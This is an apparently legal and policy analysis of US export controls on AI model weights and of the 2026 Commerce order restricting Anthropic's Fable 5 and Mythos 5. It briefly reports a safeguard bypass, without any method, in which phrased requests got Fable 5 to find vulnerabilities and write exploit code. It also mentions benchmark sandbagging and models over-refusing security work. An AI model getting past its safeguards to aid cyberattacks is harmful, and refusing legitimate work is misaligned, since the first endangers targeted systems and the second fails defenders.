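The entry required a licence for every destination, including Canada and Britain. BIS made an exception for companies from the United States and 18 places that it trusted to prevent diversion, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and much of western Europe. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 member states and left out countries such as Poland, Austria and Portugal.

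The exception depended more on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters than on where the servers stood. A Californian developer could have stored its own weights in a secure data centre in Lisbon, but it would have needed a licence to give them to the Lisbon bank from the earlier example, and BIS would normally have refused one. Renting a server in Frankfurt would not have helped the bank, because it would still have been a Portuguese company.

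The bank could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule restricted foreign customers' access to the model's weights but not to its outputs. BIS said that the rule placed no new restrictions on apps and APIs, and that its focus on the physical location of weights would let people everywhere use even the most advanced models.

BIS also relaxed the deemed-export rule, which covers showing controlled technology to foreign colleagues. Companies from the trusted countries did not need licences for their permanent regular employees. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a Californian laboratory could have worked with the weights without a licence, though a short-term contractor might have needed one. Without this relief, the listing would have disrupted the laboratories it was meant to protect, because they hire from all over the world.

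BIS warned American cloud companies that they could help break the law without exporting anything themselves. If a provider in Virginia trains a large model for the US subsidiary of a Brazilian company and hands over the weights in Virginia, the weights have not left the country, but BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send them to its parent. It told providers to ask such customers about their plans, and to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

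### Models trained abroad on American chips

BIS also claimed jurisdiction, anywhere in the world, over closed weights that met the threshold if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to the EAR. It treated such weights as products of American technology. Later fine-tuning on other chips would not have removed them from its jurisdiction.

Suppose a company in Paris trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in its own data centre. It would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a bank in São Paulo, even if no American took part in the deal. A Chinese developer that had trained a similar model in Beijing would also have needed an American licence to give the weights to another company in Shanghai.

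In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn called the scope of this provision "breathtaking" and expected few closed frontier models to fall outside it. The firm also doubted that the provision would work, because BIS's claims over foreign products had arguably outgrown its ability to enforce them, and it was unclear whether foreign developers would learn of this one or accept it. The Paris company might well have complied because it would need more chips, but the Beijing company already faced severe limits on buying them, so BIS had less to threaten it with.

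### Guarding the file

A company that relied on the exception for trusted countries had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards, which would have applied from January 2026, eight months after most of the rule. The standards included "FedRAMP High", the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless an alarm system covered the perimeter and someone could respond within 15 minutes. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country could not have unescorted access.

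The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave those machines through any connection, to guard against someone copying the weights out in pieces. If a connection's normal rate was fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months, only a narrow, well-defined API could use that connection.

A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which would take six months to move at about 63 kilobytes a second. A chatbot sending 50 tokens a second to each of 1,000 users, at about four bytes a token, transmits 200 kilobytes a second. An ordinary commercial service would therefore have needed the stricter kind of connection.

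No other law discussed so far contains such specific duties to protect weights from theft. But these duties were conditions for sending weights abroad, so BIS did not impose them on a company that kept its weights in the United States. The entry also did not require anyone to test the model for dangerous behaviour.

### The two exclusions

BIS did not control published weights. The general exclusion of published technology already covered them, but BIS also defended leaving them uncontrolled on policy grounds. It knew of no open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights allowed small research groups to study safety and small firms to build products, such as translation tools, that the large laboratories lacked the expertise to make. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said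 the government would keep watching.

A private model derived from published weights also stayed outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded a generous limit. BIS's explanation gave the basic limit as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the regulation itself set it at 2.5 × 10^25.

The second exclusion freed closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was available to download. The regulation expressed this idea as a number of operations. Call that number N: the operations needed to match the best open model, as measured by widely used benchmarks, with the most efficient published training methods. A closed model trained with C operations was controlled only if:

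C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ N

Suppose a Californian company has a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and matching the best open model would take 6 × 10^25. The closed model is above both numbers, so the company needs a licence to send the weights to the Lisbon bank. Then another developer releases a much stronger open model, which raises N to 3 × 10^26. The Californian model is now below N, and the company no longer needs a licence under this entry to send the weights to Lisbon. A rival's closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations remains controlled. The result is the same whether the new open model comes from the United States or China.

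The company would have needed official support for its conclusion. It could have relied on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if either had been issued, or it could have asked BIS to classify the model. BIS added that N should not fall as algorithms improved, so a model that had become exempt from control would remain exempt.

The exclusion counted training operations instead of comparing the models themselves, so it would have failed whenever open developers succeeded through efficiency rather than scale. Suppose the new open model in the example is just as strong, but its developer has found a way to train it with only 5 × 10^24 operations and has published the method. Matching it now takes far fewer operations, so N does not rise to 3 × 10^26. The Californian model stays controlled even though anyone can download a better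 one, which is exactly when BIS meant the exclusion to apply.

The opposite error was also possible. BIS recognised that closed developers had secret methods for training more capable models with the same number of operations. A company using such methods could have trained a model that was better than any open one with fewer than N operations, and then exported its weights freely. Comparing models directly on benchmarks would have avoided both errors, though developers can train models to do well on benchmarks, or to do badly if a low score has legal advantages.

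### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested. They objected mostly to the rule's chip controls, which also set quotas on how much computing power most countries could buy. Nvidia had campaigned against the quotas, while Anthropic had urged the government to keep the chip controls with some changes.

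The complaint about innovation is weaker when applied to the listing of weights. The entry covered only the largest closed models, and developers could still sell access to them worldwide. BIS had estimated that the entire rule, including its chip controls, would add about 800 submissions to its workload. The diplomatic complaint is stronger. The rule allowed German companies to receive model weights but treated their Polish and Portuguese competitors as likely to lose or misuse them. Those competitors had reason to resent this, since all three countries belong to the EU and NATO.

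Deleting the rule took another 18 months. Meanwhile, companies had to decide how far to trust a press release saying officials would not enforce it. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes them as making risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's audit agency to determine whether the press release was a rule. If it was, the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

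On 26 February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a rule for review that would have repealed parts of the framework, but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS formally made the repeal in the November rule, which it presented as completing the May 2025 decision, and pointed out that the government had never enforced the old rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips, and an exception for companies that manufacture them.

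The 2025 announcement had promised a replacement. The November rule replaced some of the chip controls but not 4E091. The table shows the effect on a closed model that had met the threshold and fell under neither exclusion.

| What happens to the model | Under ECCN 4E091, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Californian company stores its weights in its own data centre in Frankfurt | Licence exception, with security conditions | No licence |
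| It gives the weights to a bank in Lisbon | Licence, normally refused | No licence |
| It gives the weights to an ordinary software company in Beijing | Licence, normally refused | No licence |
| A French company gives weights trained on Nvidia chips to a bank in São Paulo | Licence, normally refused | No US licence |
| The Californian company publishes the weights | No licence | No licence |

The right-hand column assumes that no other control applies. BIS still restricts certain recipients and purposes, and could send the Californian company an is-informed letter before it delivered anything to Beijing. But the company no longer needs permission by default, as it would have under 4E091, so BIS has to notice the plan in time to stop it. In practice, the main obstacle to the transfer is that no leading American laboratory would want to hand its most valuable asset to a competitor.

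### No entry in the multilateral lists

The United States listed model weights unilaterally. Most dual-use controls come from common lists agreed by one of four groups of states. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and general dual-use technology, and the other three groups cover nuclear technology, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. None of their lists has an entry for general-purpose AI models.

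The EU combines the four lists in Annex I to its Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation 2021/821. The annex has an old entry for "neural computers", inherited from Wassenaar, which covers hardware built to imitate neurons, not a trained network running on ordinary chips. In September 2025, the European Commission added quantum computers, equipment for making chips and some advanced computing chips to the annex, but not AI models.

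A French company can therefore usually send weights to Brazil without a licence from its own government. The exceptions resemble American end-use controls. An exporter needs authorisation for unlisted items if the authorities tell it that the items may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. If the exporter knows of such a use, it must report it. Member states can also control unlisted items on grounds of public security, so France could create its own entry for weights without the other states.

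Wassenaar is unlikely to add model weights to its common control list soon, because its members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have coordinated some national controls outside the formal process, for example on quantum computers. They could do the same for model weights, but first they would have to agree on what to control.

The American entry was weaker without a common list. No foreign government was applying an equivalent rule, so BIS had to rely on its jurisdiction over chips to reach models trained abroad. If a European or Asian developer had trained a comparable model on non-American chips, 4E091 would not have covered it.

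### Open-weight models under export law

Published weights fall outside the EAR because the rules control the release of technology to particular people and places, and anyone can download a published file. Requiring a licence to send someone that file would achieve nothing. The exclusion also protects ordinary science, since researchers could hardly work if they needed permission to discuss published results with foreign colleagues.

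BIS accepted that companies could publish the weights of even the strongest models. The Diffusion Rule's security standards state that they do not prevent intentional publication. A Californian company could therefore have posted a model's weights on a public website without permission, even though storing the same file in Frankfurt could have required guards and windowless rooms. A future government could try to require a licence before publication, but it would have to answer the argument that succeeded in *Bernstein*, that a licence to publish is a prior restraint on speech.

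*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". Kimi K2 is a useful case for examining which chokepoints US law offers, because its developer disclosed the figures needed to apply the American rules. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released K2 in July 2025 and has since published stronger models. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula therefore puts its training compute at 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^24 operations.

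That is about a thirtieth of the old threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered K2 even if Moonshot had kept it secret. In fact, anyone can download it. The licence requires very large commercial users to display the model's name but lets people pass the weights on, so K2 almost certainly counts as published. An American who downloads it and emails a copy to Brazil needs no licence from BIS. Export law would not help the US government keep K2 out of American hospitals or agencies, because K2 would be an import.

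K2 would not have helped an American company under the second exclusion either. The methods Moonshot described suggest that matching the model takes roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. N would therefore have stayed far below 10^26, and the exclusion would not have exempted any closed model, even if K2 had outperformed them all.

The EAR apply again when someone builds a private model from a public one. Suppose a security company in Texas trains K2 further to find flaws in industrial control systems and doesn't publish the new weights. BIS has jurisdiction over those weights because they are unpublished and located in the United States. Most transfers of them currently need no licence, but BIS could impose a licence requirement on the company by letter. BIS could not do the same to a Chinese company that made the same improvement in China, unless the chips or other American technology gave it jurisdiction.

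Chips are the more obvious chokepoint, because a developer must train a frontier model before publishing it, and the controls on chip sales and rentals make training harder for Chinese companies. Moonshot's figures show the limits of these controls. In principle, a cluster of 758 H100 chips, just within the remote-access limit, could complete 3 × 10^24 operations in about four months at 40% of peak speed. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. K2's weights occupy about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so the same cluster could run 47 copies at once.

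The remaining restrictions depend on who uses the model. An American cloud company that set up K2 for a foreign missile laboratory could break the ban on supporting weapons proliferation, even though anyone can download the weights. The ban does not stop the laboratory from downloading K2 and running it on its own computers.

### How well the label fits

Closed weights resemble other dual-use items more closely than most software does. A few companies hold them and know where the copies are. These companies have no commercial reason to distribute the weights, so a licence requirement does little harm to their business as long as customers can still buy hosted access. One unauthorised copy could do lasting damage, which is a good reason to review transfers in advance. Encryption software had almost none of these features, because its makers wanted to sell copies to everyone.

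A licence requirement mainly affects transfers that a company chooses to make, but the greater danger is probably theft. The security conditions in 4E091 addressed theft only for weights stored abroad. A government worried about spies would want the same protection for weights stored in the United States, and export law is an awkward way to provide it because those weights are not being exported.

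The value of the control also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If an equally capable open model appears six months after a closed one, controlling the closed weights delays foreign users by six months at most. That delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix security flaws that the model can find. It is worth much less if the aim is to keep a foreign army from ever using such models, since the army can wait and download one.

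A workable listing would therefore need a reliable way to release weights from control once comparable ones were public. BIS recognized this in 2025 and tried to make its entry cover fewer models as open models improved, whereas the encryption rules had kept restricting products that customers could already get elsewhere. But the BIS test measured the compute needed to match an open model, when the relevant fact was that anyone could download the model for free.

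## Access to a model as an export: the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When BIS put model weights under export control in 2025, it did not restrict hosted access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if the weights never moved. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

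### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests they classify as useful for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

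Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

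Lutnick required a licence to send either model abroad or to move it between or within foreign countries. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement also covered releasing the models to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

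Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern.

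On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. So for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, which is the same model with stronger safeguards.

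Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
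| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US institutions and their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with Anthropic and the government discussing other partners |

Anthropic no longer needed a licence after 30 June, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 next.

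### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's security case. According to Sacks, whose account appears in Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly sent the letter as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

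In his letter, Lutnick cited a different danger, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. This last concern fits export control best because it is about who received the model.

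Anthropic replied that the Amazon report showed nothing special, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when the company repeated the exercise. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a successor to the Chinese model discussed in the previous section. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere, including from China.

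Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong commercial interest in the result. But the government has published no evidence against that result, and HEAL Security reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The test can't show how the same bypass would have performed on harder targets. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A bypass that gave the public all of that ability would have been serious, and by 12 June Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so officials had little experience of it in public use.

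Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the letter went out; if not, it is hard to see how their work supported the order.

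To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic also committed to the government to look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments. Dual-use law contains no general duty to make a model safe, but Commerce obtained a design change and continuing safety promises by threatening to keep the product off the market.

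### The two legal authorities

Lutnick relied first on a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It helps the government that one example of such a control in the statute is informing a person that they need a licence. But the section concerns technologies that officials have already identified as emerging or foundational, and Congress prescribed a process for identifying them.

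Within a week, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised this point in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that they believed the section required, and if not, why it thought it could skip it. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that none was necessary. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS doesn't necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. His answer is reasonable for ordinary letters under the end-use rules, but less convincing for a letter that also claims to control an emerging technology.

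The second authority was one of those end-use rules, 15 CFR 744.22(b). It lets BIS require a licence when the agency sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user. But the rule concerns the military-intelligence services of particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported abilities give the intelligence risk some factual basis, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that "is informed" letters usually concern dealings with specific parties.

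The government could defend the order's breadth by arguing that a ban limited to users in China and Russia would be easy to avoid. A Chinese intelligence officer, for example, can open an account through a shell company in Canada. That is a fair reason to check customers in third countries, but a weaker reason to treat a Canadian hospital the same way as a shell company.

### Is a model "technology"?

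Both authorities control the export or transfer of an item, so Commerce had to show that there was an item and that using the model transferred it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless summarizes the government's position that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This describes the law's purpose well, but the difficulty is in meeting its definitions of an item and of an export or transfer.

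The statute defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of some other item, and the EAR use the word "required". The drawings for a gravity meter are technology because a factory needs them to build one. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The obvious candidate is hacking tools, many of which have been on the control list since 2022. But people wrote hacking tools long before these models existed, so the models would qualify only if "necessary" meant something closer to "helpful".

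The weights are a better candidate for the controlled item. Rozenshtein, a law professor who considered the government's authority plausible overall, calls them the cleanest fit, and BIS had classed weights as technology in its 2025 listing. If they are the controlled item, though, the order covers only people who receive or handle them. That would include some of Anthropic's foreign engineers but not a customer with a chatbot subscription. Rozenshtein warns that the order could shut out researchers whom the company needed to repair the safeguards.

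Lutnick imposed the requirement on the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model", not just on their weights. Mayer Brown believes that this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has listed "models" among the forms it can take since at least 1996, when the word meant other kinds of model.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

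The law treats a Canadian programmer in Toronto differently from one living in San Jose on a temporary work visa, even if each asks Fable 5 to fix a bug in a program that drafts contracts and each gets back 40 lines of corrected code.

The Toronto programmer's case depends on whether a controlled item left the United States. The weights stayed there, and the 40 lines sent to Canada were ordinary contract software, which needs no licence to go there. BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing support the conclusion that no controlled item was exported, since they treat remote use of software as a service. Mayer Brown also argues that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, implies that BIS does not already have that power. This is only moderate evidence, because just one chamber has passed the bill and its supporters may have wanted to remove doubt.

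Commerce has to use the deemed-export rule for the programmer in San Jose, so it must show a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic released Fable 5's weights or design to the programmer, since she learns nothing about either.

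The essay also argues from object code, which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign colleague as a release of the source. Someone who uses a hosted model receives less than that colleague does. This argument only helps people inside the United States, because sending controlled object code to Toronto is an ordinary export. The Toronto programmer's case has to rest on Anthropic having sent her no part of the model.

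BIS could reinterpret its own rules, but it had left the three opinions on its website. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes Lutnick as extending laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to the "mere usage" of AI models.

### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce's best reply may rest on distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model thereby gains some of the strong one's abilities. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If enough answers amount to a partial copy, Commerce could argue that access to the model is a slow way of transferring it.

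BIS had already accepted part of that reasoning in its 2025 listing, which included a rule on models trained on a stronger model's text. That rule controlled the new model's weights but did not restrict the sale of answers.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the distillation argument on the ground that object code isn't a release merely because laborious extraction is possible. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user, but less so for a laboratory that runs thousands of accounts day and night to collect training data, because it is actually extracting something. Even that laboratory gets only an imitation of the model's behaviour, not the weights. The distillation argument would justify a limit on bulk questioning, perhaps with checks on very large accounts, far more easily than a ban that covers a programmer fixing one bug.

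### The answers themselves

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, which avoids the problem of release because Anthropic clearly releases each answer to the person who asked for it. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks, the answer may itself be technology, and sending it to a foreigner may be an export.

This seems right for some answers. If a model gave a user in Moscow a new, working method of breaking into a power company's control system, an export-control officer would care little that a machine had written it. The rules on intrusion software already cover some information of this kind. Published information is exempt, though. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed as previously known, so an answer that only repeated public details of them would be exempt.

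But almost none of the model's answers are like this, and Lutnick restricted the whole model. Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce would need to justify such a ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend largely on the disputed facts about the bypass. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that answers nobody has yet requested do not exist, so restricting them in advance looks like controlling potential access, which BIS said in 2016 was not a release.

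Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as published software, because hundreds of millions of people could use it. The essay considers this plausible. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the company's other best argument, since Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 while keeping the model itself secret. Commerce would have faced the reverse problem, because if every answer releases the model, Anthropic had arguably released it to the public before the letter arrived.

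Officials had other tools, but these also had problems. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models with specified technical features in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that it has not yet listed permanently. Every developer would then know which abilities worry the government, but the listing would not make prompting a model an export. The Treasury Department already bans some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). But that act bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

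### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic negotiated over the order and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, but its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

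Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped officials from enforcing the order during the case. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claims that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

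According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. That is true, but an end-use control doesn't depend on classification. The argument that access is not an export was much stronger, for the reasons given above. The procedural claim faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let courts review agency decisions. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its authority or had violated the Constitution.

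Legion's speech argument was that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which IEEPA protects to keep ideas moving freely across borders. This argument may not have applied to the order, because Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. A direct First Amendment claim would also have had problems. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Legion would have had to rely on its own right to receive the model's answers rather than on its Canadian developers' rights.

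EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Daniel Bernstein's case in the 1990s, believes limits on model access raise the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption limits. The concern about officials' discretion applies well to Lutnick's order, which had two features Judge Fletcher objected to in *Bernstein*, vague security grounds and a lack of court review. But Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, whereas Legion wanted to use a product whose code Anthropic kept secret.

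Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. As a result, no court has ruled on the government's view that access is an export. The next customer to sue may not get a ruling either, because a lawsuit can easily take longer than 18 days.

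### Checking passports

To comply with an order that depends on nationality, a provider must know its users' nationality, which online services rarely do. A billing address shows where someone lives and a network address suggests where they are, but neither shows citizenship. The export rules also take immigration status into account. Under the EAR, a Brazilian engineer with a green card, which gives permanent residence, is not a foreign person, but her Brazilian colleague on a temporary work visa is. Anthropic would need to see immigration papers to tell them apart.

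Foreign users are even harder to identify when they reach a model through a business customer. If a hospital's software company builds a product on Anthropic's API, Anthropic may never learn which nurses use it. It would have to require the software company to check the hospital, and the hospital to check its staff. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A provider with that data could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, so fewer people would join foreign users in objecting.

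R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This seems mistaken for hosted models, since Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint and both models were offline worldwide by midnight. The order's failure was its imprecision, because it stopped defenders in the United States as well as foreign spies. Andrew Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes a broader change from controlling objects, such as weights and chips, to controlling who may use a capability and for what. This leaves much of the work to companies, which have to judge their customers' identities and intentions on the government's behalf.

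### No published standard

Developers still don't know what would trigger another letter. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, new releases would stop across the industry, because no company can yet make a model whose safeguards nobody can bypass. Commerce has not published a threshold separating minor bypasses from dangerous ones, or an appeal procedure.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. The government might score it differently, but the disagreement would then be about something specific. A scale written by developers also needs outside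 scrutiny, since developers benefit from low scores.

Without a standard, it is difficult to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI limited its next model to approved partners on 26 June at the government's request, although only Anthropic received a letter that took a product off the market.

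Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process that President Trump had created by executive order ten days before the letter. He probably meant this as reassurance that the process would work. But a company deciding whether to volunteer also has to consider that Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model before release and still received the letter.

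### Customers abroad

The order, issued on security grounds, cut off allied governments as well as businesses. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models' safety. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, and the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security.

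On 3 August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Lutnick and other officials that sudden restrictions would lead companies and governments to adopt Chinese models as insurance. They asked the officials to provide, within 30 days, the government's standards, legal authorities and rebuttal process. As evidence, they cited the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory on the US trade blacklist, which had roughly doubled after the June order. That increase, to which other news may have contributed, reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers switched.

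The senators also wrote that when OpenAI models broke into another company's network in July, that company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. Anthropic's settlement with the government may add to this problem, since its new classifier blocks more legitimate coding work. A foreign security team now has two reasons to keep a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers: the US government can't cut off access to it, and it is less likely to refuse the team's requests.

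## China's proposed export controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on China's most advanced AI technology. Unlike the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the controls would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet. A company abroad that keeps a Chinese model on its own servers is safe from American orders, but it needs Beijing to allow the export of the next version.

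### An old catalogue with new entries

China controls technology exports under two systems. The Export Control Law covers military and dual-use items, much as American law does. The October proposal falls under the second system, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which is based on the Foreign Trade Law. The catalogue covers know-how that the government wants to keep in the country or monitor, whether or not it has military uses. Its entries range from traditional Chinese medicine to spacecraft control.

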